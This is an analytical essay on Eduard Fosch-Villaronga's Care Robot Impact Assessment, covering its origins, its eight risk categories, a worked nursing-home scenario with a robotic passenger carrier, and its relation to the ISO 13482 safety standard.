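# Eduard Fosch-Villaronga's Care Robot Impact Assessment (CRIA)

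## Why care robots were thought to need their own impact assessment

The Care Robot Impact Assessment (CRIA) is a method for finding and reducing the legal and ethical risks of a particular care robot in the place where people will use it. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga, a legal scholar from Barcelona, proposed it in 2015. He meant it for engineers who develop machines that carry, support or wait on people, and who often do not know which laws apply to them. Developers describe the setting and the robot, work through eight kinds of risk, and choose measures against those they find.

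The method first appeared in "Creation of a Care Robot Impact Assessment", a five-page paper in a journal of the World Academy of Science, Engineering and Technology (WASET), volume 9, issue 6. Fosch-Villaronga also presented it that summer at a conference on social robots in New York, where he says it was well received. The paper has room for little more than an outline. The full version is in his doctoral thesis, *Towards a Legal and Ethical Framework for Personal Care Robots*, which he defended on 28 June 2017. The thesis is about 340 pages long and applies the whole procedure to three robots.

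The thesis draws a good deal on the time Fosch-Villaronga spent with engineers. In 2014 he became the first lawyer to attend a summer school on medical and service robots in Lausanne. He later tried the framework out conceptually at Adele Robots, a company in Asturias, and on research visits to Tufts University and the Swiss institute EPFL. By the time he and Hadassah Drukarch published *On Healthcare Robots* (2021), he was an assistant professor at eLaw, Leiden University's centre for law and digital technologies.

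### Personal care robots and impact assessments

The term "personal care robot" comes from ISO 13482, a voluntary international safety standard of 2014. It covers service robots that act directly to improve a person's quality of life, excluding medical uses. The standard divides them into three types. A person carrier takes someone from one place to another. One example is Toyota's i-Real, a single seat on motorised wheels. A physical assistant supports or strengthens the body, like Honda's walking assist device, which people with weak leg muscles wear. A mobile servant, such as Panasonic's delivery robot HOSPI(R), moves about and performs tasks like fetching objects or passing on information.

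The medical exclusion causes more trouble than one might expect. An exoskeleton that helps someone walk to the shops is a personal care robot, but the same exoskeleton used in a rehabilitation clinic is a medical device and falls under a different body of law.

An impact assessment is a structured process for working out in advance how a new project or technology will affect people and how to reduce the harm. The organisation behind the project normally consults the people affected. Governments have long used such assessments for the environment and public health. Fosch-Villaronga took two later kinds as his models. The first, the privacy impact assessment (PIA), deals with risks to privacy. Since May 2018, Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, has required a version of it, the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), wherever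 processing personal data is likely to create a high risk. The second, the surveillance impact assessment (SIA), is broader. David Wright and Charles Raab, who set out the idea in 2012, wanted assessors of surveillance systems to consider social, economic, financial and psychological effects too, and effects on groups as well as individuals. A European research project, SAPIENT, then developed the method, and within three years researchers were testing it. The extension of the technique from privacy to surveillance encouraged Fosch-Villaronga to think it could also be extended to care robots.

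### The argument for a separate instrument

Fosch-Villaronga starts by complaining that lawyers writing about robots at the time mostly discussed agency, responsibility and rights in the abstract, without considering particular machines. Alain Bensoussan (2015), in *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?*, wanted robots to have their own legal status, distinct from that of people, things and animals. That proposal is no use to an engineer building a motorised walking frame. The roboticists whom Fosch-Villaronga met in Lausanne told him that they had no legislation or guidelines on care robots, and he concluded that most of them try first and ask forgiveness later. The European Parliament had asked for legislation on robots, but this did not help anyone building one in 2017. The public was also uneasy, and in a 2012 Eurobarometer survey 60% of respondents wanted a ban on robots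 in the care of children, elderly and disabled people.

The evidence for this complaint is thin, consisting of a literature review and a lawyer's conversations in laboratories, with no survey of developers. The complaint also fits some parts of the law better than others. A designer can learn almost nothing from the word "dignity", whereas product safety and data protection law contain long lists of duties, and the developer's difficulty is knowing which list applies, as with the exoskeleton. Still, Fosch-Villaronga and Albo-Canals (2019) repeated the complaint after the thesis. Two more sets of guidance had appeared by then, a British standard on the ethical design of robots and a document on ethical design from the engineering association IEEE, but they still found guiding principles too general for roboticists to work from.

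The next premise is that a PIA or an SIA covers only some of a robot's effects. For PIAs, Fosch-Villaronga relied on the French data protection authority, CNIL, whose 2012 method covered only the risks that processing personal data poses to privacy. A developer who applies that method to a robot that brings people drinks will ask what its camera stores and who can see the pictures, but not whether the robot might mistake a bottle of cleaning fluid for a bottle of water. That mistake is one of the events that Fosch-Villaronga wanted developers to fear.

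Article 35 covers more than CNIL's method did. It requires an assessment when there is a high risk to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons", and the GDPR's recitals list discrimination, financial loss and physical damage among the harms that processing can cause. If a hospital's robot profiles patients by mood and uses the profiles to decide whom to visit, the hospital has to consider unequal treatment and lost autonomy as well as confidentiality. Fosch-Villaronga therefore understated the DPIA's scope. This is a little odd, since he cites Article 35 and borrows from European data protection authorities the idea that a risk-based approach covers every potential adverse effect.

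The premise still holds in a narrower form. Article 35 covers only risks that come from processing personal data, so it does not cover the harm when a carrier's brakes fail, or when a nursing home buys robots and dismisses half its night staff. An exoskeleton that misreads its wearer's gait and throws her to the floor is a harder case, because the gait readings are arguably personal data. The duty also falls on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data, which will often be the hospital. A manufacturer who sells the robot and never touches the data does not have to carry out an assessment under Article 35, although manufacturers were the people Fosch-Villaronga most wanted to reach. In a policy paper written after his doctorate, he also warned that the GDPR may prove ineffective where artificial intelligence is used.

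A surveillance impact assessment (SIA) is broader, since it covers psychological and economic harm, but it is meant for surveillance systems. An assessor can treat a robot with cameras as a surveillance system and learn something about it, but not much about whether it will drop the person it is carrying.

Fosch-Villaronga granted that developers could only run several assessments side by side at the time, but he argued that this would leave gaps. One was liability when a robot causes harm by its own decision, with no human error behind it, so that nobody is clearly liable. He was also concerned about the dignity of patients cared for by a machine instead of a nurse, the jobs that care workers might lose, and the feelings that people project onto machines. The list was reasonable in 2015, but a year later the British standard BS 8611 named deception, addiction, loss of trust and employment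 among the ethical hazards of robots and suggested ways to reduce them. By the date of the thesis, a diligent developer using a DPIA, ISO 13482 and BS 8611 could therefore have covered most of the list. Liability remained a gap, but it is an odd item for an impact assessment because the question of who pays after harm has occurred is more a doubt about the law than an effect of the robot.

A better reason for a single assessment is that remedies in one area cause problems in another. If gaps were the only problem, each could be filled with another specialised assessment. Fosch-Villaronga suggests, for example, that a developer might give a wheeled passenger carrier the ability to communicate, to make up for the human contact its user loses when no porter pushes the chair. That may well help with loneliness, but it may also put a microphone in the seat, and someone must then decide where the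 recordings go. If a psychologist and a data protection lawyer report separately, each can be right about their own area and the chair can still be badly designed.

A further question is whether the single instrument should be specific to care robots. Fosch-Villaronga built CRIA on ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management. He observed that the standard supplies principles and a process but nothing about any particular field, which is why people had devised PIAs and environmental assessments separately. The researchers of RoboLaw, an EU-funded project on the regulation of robots, were more doubtful about treating robots as a class. In an account of the project for the website Robohub, they pointed out that "robot" is not a technical term in engineering or in law. They argued that a robot is still a product, and that its technical qualities do not by themselves justify a change of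 legal perspective. Other sceptics compared robot law to "the law of the horse", an old joke about lawyers who invent a subject out of an object that the ordinary law of sale and injury already handles. These are objections to special legislation, which CRIA does not require. A developer can accept all of the RoboLaw researchers' arguments and still want help finding the ordinary law that applies to an exoskeleton.

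Cost is a harder problem. Wright and Paul De Hert had already asked whether privacy impact assessments (PIAs) should be compulsory, since they add expense and conflict with the aim of reducing regulatory burdens. A CRIA covers eight kinds of risk instead of one, so it will cost at least as much as a PIA.

### Four objections to starting from the robot

CRIA works from the bottom up, starting with a particular robot and identifying the rules that apply to it. Most European work started with existing law and applied it to robots. The chief example was a 2012 proposal for a green paper (a discussion document for policymakers) on legal issues in robotics. It came out of euRobotics, a European coordination project. A research centre at the University of Würzburg helped prepare the proposal and announced it in *Suggestion for a green paper on the legal framework for robotics* (2013). The drafters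 mapped existing legislation and then applied it to cases, treating self-driving cars as a topic in motor law and privacy with assistive robots as an instance of privacy with computers. They considered the bottom-up approach and rejected it for four reasons, each of which Fosch-Villaronga tried to answer.

They feared that anyone who starts from a single robot will overlook legal issues. Fosch-Villaronga replied that concrete cases give a realistic idea of how the technology works and what problems come with it. That is true, but it doesn't answer their concern, because a case reveals only the problems that occur in it. CRIA guards against omissions with a fixed list of eight kinds of risk, which is a top-down device because Fosch-Villaronga assembled it from the RoboLaw project's legal headings.

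Fosch-Villaronga's argument about fragmentation was stronger. The green paper's drafters wanted to avoid splitting the problem into parts, but he favoured doing so because a small, definite risk scenario makes it easier to identify the relevant legislation. This is surely right for a developer, who has one robot and needs to know which rules apply to it. A legislator dealing with many such analyses might agree with the drafters.

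The drafters also thought that bottom-up work would miss what robots have in common with one another and with other technology. Fosch-Villaronga answered that only someone who knows the concrete cases can tell which similarities are real. He gave the example of a drone and a care robot, which differ in their ability to fly but may threaten privacy in much the same way. His answer holds if someone compares the cases afterwards. He did this himself for three robots, but a company that assesses its own exoskeleton has no reason to.

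The last objection was that the bottom-up approach takes too long, and his reply to it is his weakest. He said that a lack of time must not compromise the protection of users, and that European policy was moving towards impact assessments in any case. But delay also harms users if robots reach the wards before the analysis is finished. His own experience tends to support the green paper's objection. He could not assess every aspect of every sub-type, so he chose one robot for each of the three types, mostly robots whose makers he had met. A better answer would have been that under CRIA each developer assesses their own robot, so the public does not have to wait for one office to assess them all.

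Fosch-Villaronga described the thesis as an attempt to combine the two directions, which is the more defensible description given the reply about omissions. He kept to this combination when he, Drukarch and Calleja later built a research project, LIAISON, on what they call a hybrid of the two.

### Van Wynsberghe's framework and the missing law

The nearest thing to CRIA before 2015 came from ethics. Aimee van Wynsberghe, a philosopher of technology, had been developing a method called care centred value sensitive design since 2012. It builds on value sensitive design, which comes from computer ethics. According to *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, value sensitive design holds that moral and social values should be requirements for a good technology, alongside its practical functions. Critics had objected that this leaves open which values count. Van Wynsberghe answered by drawing on care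 ethics, which starts from relationships, roles and responsibilities rather than duties or consequences.

She took the details from the care ethicist Joan Tronto, who divides care into four stages: someone notices a need, takes responsibility for it, does the physical work, and finds out how well the work met the need. The corresponding values are attentiveness, responsibility, competence and reciprocity. An ethicist and a roboticist observe a care practice, analyse the values in it, compare scenarios and make recommendations, and they may repeat the later steps with a new prototype. *Parity and the Resolution of Value Conflicts in Design* lists the variables that affect the result: the context (a hospital or a nursing home), the practice (lifting or feeding), the people involved, and whether the robot assists a carer or replaces one.

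CRIA's opening steps closely resemble this. Fosch-Villaronga also asks first about the setting and then about the robot, and he cites van Wynsberghe for the point that hospital wards differ and that it can matter whether an institution is religious. He also shares her view that a team can make only small changes to hardware or software late in development, whereas an early evaluation may alter the whole interface or the robot's degree of autonomy.

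Fosch-Villaronga found that van Wynsberghe's method lacked any connection with the legal system. A team that applies it to a lifting robot may discover that the nurse no longer notices when the patient is frightened, but it will not help them find out whether the robot is a medical device, who is liable if it drops someone, or on what terms they may keep the camera footage. Fosch-Villaronga wanted developers to ask both kinds of question in one process. This is a mild criticism of van Wynsberghe, since she had set out to say what good care requires, and a robot that complies with every rule in force can still give poor care.

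A different weakness has since emerged, which is that few researchers use her framework. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* (2024) calls it widely acclaimed but reports that its authors know of no empirical study that follows the method. Researchers who design care robots mention it as related work but use other methods. If so few people use a method that needs an ethicist and a roboticist to work together, one that also needs a lawyer starts at a disadvantage.

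## The four steps and the eight kinds of risk

A CRIA is needed whenever someone builds a new robot or gives an existing one a new function or use. In his thesis, Fosch-Villaronga names six stages at which developers can carry it out: idea, concept, prototype, pre-launch, launch and post-launch. He wants them to repeat it, because early changes are cheap but many problems appear only once the robot is working in a real building.

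Developers begin by explaining the context. They state what people will use the robot for, since that can change the applicable law. For example, a research project normally needs approval from an ethics board and the consent of its participants, but the rules on CE marking (the mark that shows a product meets European requirements) do not yet apply if the robot is not on sale. Developers then describe the institution where the robot will be used, its aims, who makes which decisions, and its contracts with other firms. The contracts are easy to overlook. A hospital may buy exoskeletons from a company that passes the wearers' data to another company, under terms that exclude all responsibility for what happens to the data there. Finally, developers describe the technical infrastructure, such as wireless networks, cloud services and wearable sensors. A robot that needs a constant connection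 may be useless, or even harmful, when the connection fails.

The next step is to describe the robot. Developers record its hardware, software and network links, and how much it does without human control. They also describe how it interacts with people, which can range from carrying a passive passenger to holding a conversation or forming a relationship. They note who is in charge of it (the hospital, or a patient who bought it) and whether anyone might take it outside the place it was designed for.

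Fosch-Villaronga expects engineers to write both of these descriptions by themselves. To identify risks, they need help from legal experts and people with a stake in the robot, because engineers are unfamiliar with law and ethics. The group looks for "feared events" and develops them into risk scenarios. The engineers then handle most of the mitigation. In his view, they often know better than lawyers how to solve a legal problem, because lawyers may not understand the technology. He likes crude remedies, such as putting a sticker over a laptop's camera. These can be incomplete, since a sticker doesn't block the microphone, so it helps that he also wants lawyers and developers to work together throughout.

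### Where the eight categories come from

To help with the search for risks, Fosch-Villaronga supplies eight headings. He adapted them from the RoboLaw project, which began in 2012 and ran for 27 months. Its researchers had listed six legal themes for robots in general, including intellectual property. In their chapter on care robots they discussed fundamental rights, independence and autonomy, equality and access, liability and insurance, privacy, and legal capacity, and added a separate ethical analysis. Fosch-Villaronga merged the legal and ethical lists for care robots, in what he admits is a very simple way. Put as questions for a developer, his headings come to roughly this:

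| Category | What the developer has to find out |
|---|---|
| Safety | Could the robot injure someone, or harm them through fear, stress or misplaced trust? |
| Consumer robotics | Does the robot match what its advertising and certificate lead buyers to expect? |
| Liability | Who has to answer for any harm, and will anyone be able to establish what happened? |
| User rights | What data does the robot collect, for what purpose, and do people really consent? |
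| Autonomy | Does the user still make the decisions, or does the machine? |
| Dignity | Will people lose human contact, and will carers lose their work? |
| Ethics | What should the robot do when a user's wishes conflict with their safety? |
| Justice | Who will be able to afford the robot or get access to it? |

The headings overlap a good deal. RoboLaw's researchers defined autonomy as the ability to make one's own decisions about care, and independence as the ability to manage daily life by oneself. The distinction is useful because a robot can easily increase independence while reducing autonomy. But the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights contains no separate right to autonomy, and the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops and his colleagues treat it as part of privacy, which would put it under user rights. Fosch-Villaronga discusses the right to refuse purely automated decisions under autonomy,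 although it comes from Article 22 of the GDPR.

Dignity and ethics are harder still to separate. In Fosch-Villaronga's list of controls for passenger carriers, replacing workers comes under dignity, but advice on arranging the building so that robots disturb workers less comes under ethics. The wishes of elderly users appear under both ethics and autonomy. This overlap does little harm in a checklist, where finding a risk twice is better than missing it. It matters more if an institution follows his suggestion and sets up a group for each category, because two groups may each leave the same problem to the other. He later regrouped the material in his book *Robots, Healthcare, and the Law*, which has chapters on safety, consumer robotics, liability, and privacy, and one on "dignity and broader impacts", but no separate chapters for autonomy, ethics or justice.

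### Anna and the i-Resyone

The thesis applies the method to an imaginary nursing home called Queen Charlotte, which has just acquired 50 robotic passenger carriers (25 in the detailed description). The home has 270 beds on four floors. Forty residents cannot leave their beds, and about 210 could use a carrier with varying amounts of help. Nurses currently spend much of the day fetching residents from their rooms and pushing them to meals, and the residents often have to wait in line outside the dining room. The carriers are meant to collect residents at 7am, noon and 6pm, take them to appointments, and be available for outings in the residents' free time.

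Fosch-Villaronga called the machine the i-Resyone. He assembled it from Toyota's i-Real, a Panasonic bed that turns into a wheelchair, and the delivery vehicles he had seen in a hospital in Asturias. It has a single seat and can stand upright, recline or flatten into a bed. Inside the home it drives itself on fixed journeys, while outdoors the passenger shares control through two joysticks. It navigates with cameras, lasers and ultrasound, communicates with the lifts over a wireless network, and learns each resident's timetable. Its top speed of 30 km/h is an awkward choice, because he had announced an assessment of a slow indoor carrier and the standard he was using excludes anything faster than 20 km/h.

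A team of technicians, nurses and directors at the home carries out the assessment. The nurses know, for example, that some residents slip forward when a chair stops suddenly, so they can ask for a belt. Having the home do the assessment is sensible, but it moves the work from the developer to the customer, who cannot redesign the chair. The team also includes no residents, although Fosch-Villaronga says elsewhere that users should be consulted.

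Most of the risk scenarios concern a resident called Anna. In the safety scenario, she takes the carrier out in her first week, presses some buttons, and finds that it has turned into a bed. Later it detects a fault and stops in front of a garage, where she can neither move it nor phone for help while a driver waits to get out. Finally, she falls into an uncovered sewer. The controls include a simple software rule that blocks the bed mode outside the grounds, sensors that detect holes, and a means of calling the home. Fosch-Villaronga points out that a call would still leave the driver stuck, and that there may be nobody at the home to answer.

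On another outing, Anna runs over a child. The child's mother sues her, Anna blames the home, the home blames the carrier because it was driving itself, and the manufacturer replies that the warranty has expired. The proposed control is a black box that records each journey, so that a court can find out whether Anna or the carrier was steering. Fosch-Villaronga is happy to address a legal risk with a technical control like this, and one control may also deal with several risks at once. But a black box can also create a privacy risk, because it adds a record of every trip to the data the carrier already holds, such as when Anna's daughter visits and when Anna goes to the hairdresser. He therefore wants the makers to encrypt the recordings or restrict access to them. For the cameras, he suggests blurring the faces of passers-by.

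On user rights, Fosch-Villaronga points out that the carrier goes into a protective stop when it detects a physical danger but has no equivalent for data collection, so it keeps recording Anna even after she stops it. He suggests that users might opt in to data collection, but concedes that a manufacturer will say the carrier needs the data to drive safely.

The controls become vaguer as the risks become less technical. In the autonomy scenario, the chair beeps at Anna until she returns for dinner, and once takes her home when she has other plans. The controls here are still fairly specific. The home and the resident should agree beforehand whose timetable prevails, and the chair can ask permission before going to certain destinations. In the dignity scenario, Anna grows sad because she hardly sees her carers any more. Fosch-Villaronga had some evidence on the related question of jobs, since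 workers at the hospital in Asturias told him that the delivery robots were taking theirs. But the control for lost human contact is that robots should promote human contact, which only restates the aim. A control more useful to developers would require the home to spend a fixed share of the hours saved on visits to residents.

In the ethics example, Anna is tired of living and tries to drive her carrier down the stairs. The carrier stops her and reports her to the home. Fosch-Villaronga says that robots should prevent suicidal requests from being carried out, yet his summary of controls leaves the system to decide whether her free will or her safety comes first. A developer therefore gets no answer to that question from the entry. For justice, he reports a conversation with Andrea Sundaram instead of a story about Anna. Sundaram, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses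 a motorised wheelchair, complained that designers rarely ask users which controls would suit them. The listed remedies are cheaper technology and grants, but the maker of a carrier can offer only cheaper technology.

Fosch-Villaronga had expected passenger carriers to raise mainly questions of safety, user protection and liability, because the passenger only sits in them. After the exercise he concluded that dignity and ethics also mattered. This is some evidence that the fixed list makes assessors look further than they otherwise would, though assessors who must fill in eight headings will probably find something to put under each.

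### Treating a risk, and deciding which ones to treat

Under CRIA, developers can treat a risk in four ways. They can avoid it, as the hospital in Asturias did by giving its robots their own lifts and corridors. They can reduce it, for example with the rule about the bed mode. They can transfer it to an insurer, or they can retain it, which means accepting it without further action. The thesis deals mostly with reduction. Residual risk is what remains after the controls are in place, and developers have to accept it or add further safeguards. Queen Charlotte is an old building where robots and people share the lifts, so some risk of collision will remain however good the sensors are.

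These options come from ordinary risk management, and not all of them suit legal risks. Insurance can compensate the injured child's family, but it cannot restore Anna's privacy. Retention is even more doubtful, because a company may accept a small chance that a wheel will jam but has no right to accept unlawful data collection. Fosch-Villaronga writes that, in practice, developers who run into a legal limit may adapt the robot, try to get the law changed, or carry on and risk non-compliance. He does not say that the last option is an unacceptable form of risk retention, but he should, because the CRIA is a method for legal compliance.

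Fosch-Villaronga built CRIA on ISO 31000:2009 but left out the standard's evaluation step, although he quotes its sentence about evaluation shortly before setting out his own steps. Under the standard, an organisation establishes the context, identifies its risks, analyses them, evaluates which ones need treatment by comparing them with criteria it has adopted, and treats those. CRIA's two descriptive steps correspond to establishing the context, and its last two to identification and treatment. CRIA also keeps the standard's requirement for continual consultation.

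CRIA has no way of ranking or scoring risks. Fosch-Villaronga cites the usual definition of risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but he gives developers no scale for either and no threshold above which they must act. He asks them to apply an appropriate control to each risk they identify, and lets them choose the most convenient one. For uncertain risks, he refers to the precautionary principle, which calls for prudence but gives no way to decide which of two uncertain risks to deal with first.

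The result is visible in his list of controls for passenger carriers, which has well over a hundred recommendations, including stability control and plant-fibre bioplastic for the softer panels. The wording gives some guidance, since collision avoidance "should be mandatory" while many other measures "could" help. But a small company that can afford either face-blurring software or better hole detection cannot tell from the list which to buy. It also cannot tell when it has done enough, because it has no criterion for judging whether the residual risk is acceptable. And if every identified risk needs a control, assessors who think of more risks will have to pay for more controls.

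Fosch-Villaronga has some reason to avoid numerical scores. A robot that does not exist has no accident statistics, and a score of three out of five for lost dignity would look more exact than it is. But a team could rank its scenarios without such scores, by how many people they affect, how badly, and whether the harm is reversible. He comes close to this in his analysis of exoskeletons, where he gives special weight to falls because the harm may be irreversible. Any such ranking would have to exclude duties that the law already imposes.

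### The conceptual tests

Fosch-Villaronga describes his trials of CRIA at Adele Robots, Tufts and EPFL as conceptual tests. He reports positive feedback and greater awareness among the researchers he met, and he used the feedback to settle the structure of his chapters. He does not report how long an assessment took, which new risks the engineers found, or any design that was changed as a result.

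Fosch-Villaronga acknowledges as a limitation that he chose the robots largely through personal contacts. He drew on work by Jordi Albo-Canals, his host at Tufts, for the passenger carrier, and on work by the group of Mohamed Bouri, his host at EPFL, for the exoskeleton. The mobile servant was a robot that Aleksandar Rodić had presented at a workshop. Albo-Canals also co-supervised the thesis, and Rodić sat on its examining committee. Such arrangements are fairly common in doctoral research, and they gave Fosch-Villaronga, a lawyer, technical detail he would otherwise have struggled to get. They also mean that most of the people who responded to the method were already willing to work with him.

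A test like this can show that engineers understand the headings and that a lawyer with good technical contacts can fill them in. It may also expose confusions, as when the work on the i-Resyone showed that a single machine could fall into several categories of robot. But Fosch-Villaronga wrote the scenarios, chose the controls and judged the results himself, and he also invented one of the robots, Queen Charlotte. The test therefore could not show whether a company without a lawyer could complete the assessment, or whether two teams would find the same risks in the same machine. To find out whether CRIA finds more risks than existing methods do, several teams would have to assess the same real robot, some using CRIA and others using a safety standard together with a data protection assessment. Their findings would then have to be compared with what went wrong once people began to use the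 robot.

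## What the assessment adds to the ISO 13482 safety standard

Without such a trial, one can still compare CRIA with the safety standard on paper. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* in 2014. Earlier robot standards dealt with factories, where a fence usually protected workers from the robot. A fence can't protect someone a robot is lifting out of bed, so this standard sets conditions for physical contact.

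ISO 13482 sorts hazards into 15 groups, including battery charging, the robot's shape and movement, navigation errors, and incorrect decisions by the robot. The last group would include a robot confusing cleaning fluid with water, as Fosch-Villaronga feared. Manufacturers first try to remove each hazard through design, then add safeguards against what remains, and finally warn users about any danger that is left. For a chair that might tip over, this could mean a lower seat, a sensor that stops the chair on steep ground, and a maximum slope printed in the manual.

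ISO 13482 excludes medical devices, anything that travels faster than 20 km/h, toys, industrial robots, flying and water-borne robots, and military and police robots. The standard is voluntary, but it can carry legal weight in Europe because EU law presumes that a product meets the relevant safety requirements if its maker has followed a standard listed for that purpose in the Official Journal.

Fosch-Villaronga takes the division of robots into person carriers, physical assistants and mobile servants from the standard. He also starts from its hazards when he looks for safety risks, and adds some of his own for the person carrier, such as what happens when the chair turns into a bed. For the last of CRIA's four steps, he takes controls from the standard's protective measures, including stability control and limits on where a self-driving carrier may go. CRIA therefore depends on the standard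 for physical safety, and a developer who carries out a CRIA still needs a copy. He argues for going beyond the standard because he found four gaps in it.

### Unclear boundaries

A developer must first determine whether the standard applies. One type of person carrier in the standard is called a "wheeled passenger carrier", which could also describe a wheelchair. The International Federation of Robotics counts automated wheelchairs among personal service robots, and a robotics textbook lists them as person carriers. But wheelchairs are normally medical devices, which the standard excludes. Fosch-Villaronga found that neither American nor European regulators had an official category for robotic wheelchairs. He suggested that the standard should exclude only "wheelchairs recognized as medical devices". This would help makers of ordinary wheelchairs, but makers of robotic ones would still have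 to wait for regulators to classify their products.

Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that turns into a wheelchair, was the first robot to be certified as a personal care robot, and the certifiers assessed it as a mobile servant. Because its purpose is to move a person rather than fetch things, Fosch-Villaronga thought they should have used the requirements for person carriers, or those for physical assistants that are not strapped to the body. The choice matters because the standard treats hazards differently for each type of robot.

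The standard's speed limit is clear, but it has odd results. One Segway patrol model can reach 24 km/h, so it falls outside the standard, while slower Segways count as person carriers. Fosch-Villaronga worried that this leaves riders of the faster machines with less protection, although they are at greater risk. Faster vehicles may well need different rules, but excluding them from the standard helps only if those rules exist.

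Excluding toys causes a similar problem. Cole Galloway's Go Baby Go project converts shop-bought toy cars for children with cerebral palsy or Down syndrome, because wheelchairs are reserved for children over three and robotic alternatives cost tens of thousands of euros. It is unclear whether a converted car is a toy, a person carrier or a medical device.

The best of these cases is that of the delivery vehicles at the hospital in Asturias, which carry food, medicines and laundry. Fosch-Villaronga asked Gurvinder Virk, who chaired the ISO working group on the safety of personal care robots, how to classify them. Virk replied that they were industrial robots because they improved the hospital's processes and did not directly improve the patients' quality of life. Then, in 2016, Panasonic obtained personal care certification for HOSPI(R), which delivers medicines and specimens on behalf of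 hospital staff. The assessors used the category "mobile servant robot without manipulator", which comes from a Japanese standard inspired by ISO 13482. Fosch-Villaronga concluded that the two machines did practically the same work, except that the Asturias vehicles needed sensors or magnetic tape in the corridors.

He gives too little weight to that exception. The Asturias vehicles have their own corridors and lifts, so they hardly meet anyone. A robot that navigates on its own can share a corridor with patients, which creates different hazards. But Virk's test does not depend on this difference. If a delivery robot runs into a visitor, the injury is the same whether the robot was there to improve a patient's life or the hospital's efficiency.

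Fosch-Villaronga goes further with exoskeletons, suggesting that ISO 13482 certification may become useless for them. The Japanese company Cyberdyne sells medical and non-medical versions of its HAL exoskeleton. Under the EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, a device with both a medical and a non-medical purpose must meet both sets of requirements. He took this to mean that both versions would have to comply with medical device law. That seems to be a misreading, because the rule covers a single device with two purposes, and a company that sells two separate versions can argue that each has only one. Even where the rule applies, the non-medical requirements remain in force, so the standard would still be useful.

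His general answer to the boundary problem was to pay less attention to categories. He compared regulating a robot to a puzzle whose pieces are the robot's characteristics, its technology, its users, where they use it and how they interact with it. This is why CRIA begins with a description of the setting and the robot. The approach is an improvement for a developer whose machine falls between two types, because the developer can start looking for risks before anyone has classified it. But the developer still needs a regulator or a certification body to settle which certificate to apply for.

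### Fear, trust and social awareness

Fosch-Villaronga distinguished certified safety from the safety a user perceives. A robot can pass every test and still frighten the person it is meant to help. He thought the standard did not sufficiently address cognitive safety, which is protection from harm that comes through fear, trust, attachment or misunderstanding.

For exoskeletons, his main example is the fear of falling. An engineer working from the standard will treat a fall as a problem of balance and power supply. But someone who has never fallen in an exoskeleton may still be afraid of falling, especially if she cannot tell when it is about to move her leg. Older people who are afraid of falling tend to walk less, which weakens their legs and makes a fall more likely. The fear can lead to the injury that the engineer was trying to prevent, so it is hard to argue that the fear is outside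 the scope of a safety standard. Developers could check for it fairly easily, since clinicians already have questionnaires on the fear of falling.

Mobile servants raise questions of trust and social awareness. Fosch-Villaronga observed that a mobile servant needs some social interaction even though its main purpose is to perform a task, whereas a carrier can work without any. A resident whose robot brings her tablets each morning may swallow whatever it brings if she trusts it too much, or refuse her medicine if she trusts it too little. A robot with no sense of the social situation might also push between two people who are talking, or enter the room while a nurse is washing someone. Neither would hurt anyone, but both would give residents good reason to dislike the robot.

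The 2014 edition covers some mental factors. One of its 15 hazard groups deals with stress, posture and usage. Another deals with people failing to notice a robot, rather than a robot failing to notice what people are doing. The group on stress takes up about a page, while the one on robot motion takes up about eight. Page counts are a crude measure, and motion is a large subject, but the difference supports Fosch-Villaronga's view that the standard is mainly about physical harm.

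### Children and older people

The 2014 standard is meant for robots that help users "irrespective of age or capability", but ISO wrote in the introduction that future editions might include more complete numerical data on children, elderly people and pregnant women. Fosch-Villaronga complained that the standard neither defines personal care nor gives information about elderly or infirm users, the people most likely to need such care.

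This gap is serious because a collision that bruises a healthy engineer may break a 90-year-old woman's hip. It was at least partly due to a lack of research. ISO also warned that no exhaustive and internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits for impacts existed for anyone at the time.

CRIA can show the manufacturer that the force limits in use came from a different group of people, but it does not supply the right limits either. The nurses at Queen Charlotte know which residents need a belt, but they cannot say how much force a frail resident's ribs will bear. The manufacturer needs tests or medical data to find that out.

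### Privacy, dignity and fair access

The last and widest gap is that a carrier could meet the 2014 standard while recording everywhere Anna went, replacing most of her contact with nurses, and costing more than most families could pay.

One could reply that a product-safety standard is not meant to settle questions about a robot's recordings or its price. The scope of ISO 13482 is limited mainly to hazards connected with the care of people. Data protection law deals with the recordings, and public policy has to deal with the price.

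By the time of the thesis, ethical hazards also had their own standard, the British BS 8611. It applies the method of safety engineering to ethics, so designers estimate the risk each hazard poses and then take steps to reduce it. These hazards can harm psychological, social and environmental well-being. BS 8611 therefore covers a good part of what ISO 13482 leaves out, including much of cognitive safety. However, it contains recommendations instead of requirements, and it does not address who is liable for an accident or when consent to data collection is valid.

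Fosch-Villaronga's complaint also fits badly with his own view of standards. He questioned their legitimacy because they are voluntary, cost money (ISO sells this one for 204 Swiss francs), and express the industry's own interpretation of its situation. He also did not think that roboticists should have the authority to settle ethical questions. If the committee had added a clause on how much human contact a nursing home owes its residents, he would have had good grounds to object.

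The fourth gap is therefore better understood as a warning to developers than as a fault in the standard. A company may think a safety certificate proves it has done everything required, and CRIA's other seven headings should correct that impression. The first three gaps are real faults in ISO 13482, because a safety standard ought to make clear which machines it covers and protect their users, including from fear that leads to injury.

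### The revision

ISO marked the standard for revision in July 2021 and circulated a draft for comment in 2024 under a new title, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. In August 2026, the 2014 edition was still the published version and the revision was a final draft. A webinar from the certification company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, already refers to an "EN ISO 13482:2026", which suggests that the European edition is out or close to publication.

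European rules may account for some of the delay. NSAI, the Irish standards body, reports in its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) that European reviewers assessed 243 standards for official recognition between March 2024 and March 2025 and found 198 non-compliant. NSAI does not say whether ISO 13482 was among them.

The 2024 draft covers service robots in personal and professional use, which settles several boundary cases. It no longer matters whether a delivery robot improves the life of the patient or the work of the hospital. Robots with several uses come under the standard if any of those uses does. The draft excludes robot vacuum cleaners, which Virk had thought were included in 2014, because other standards cover them. It also excludes driverless industrial trucks, so the vehicles in Asturias and HOSPI(R) could still fall under different standards.

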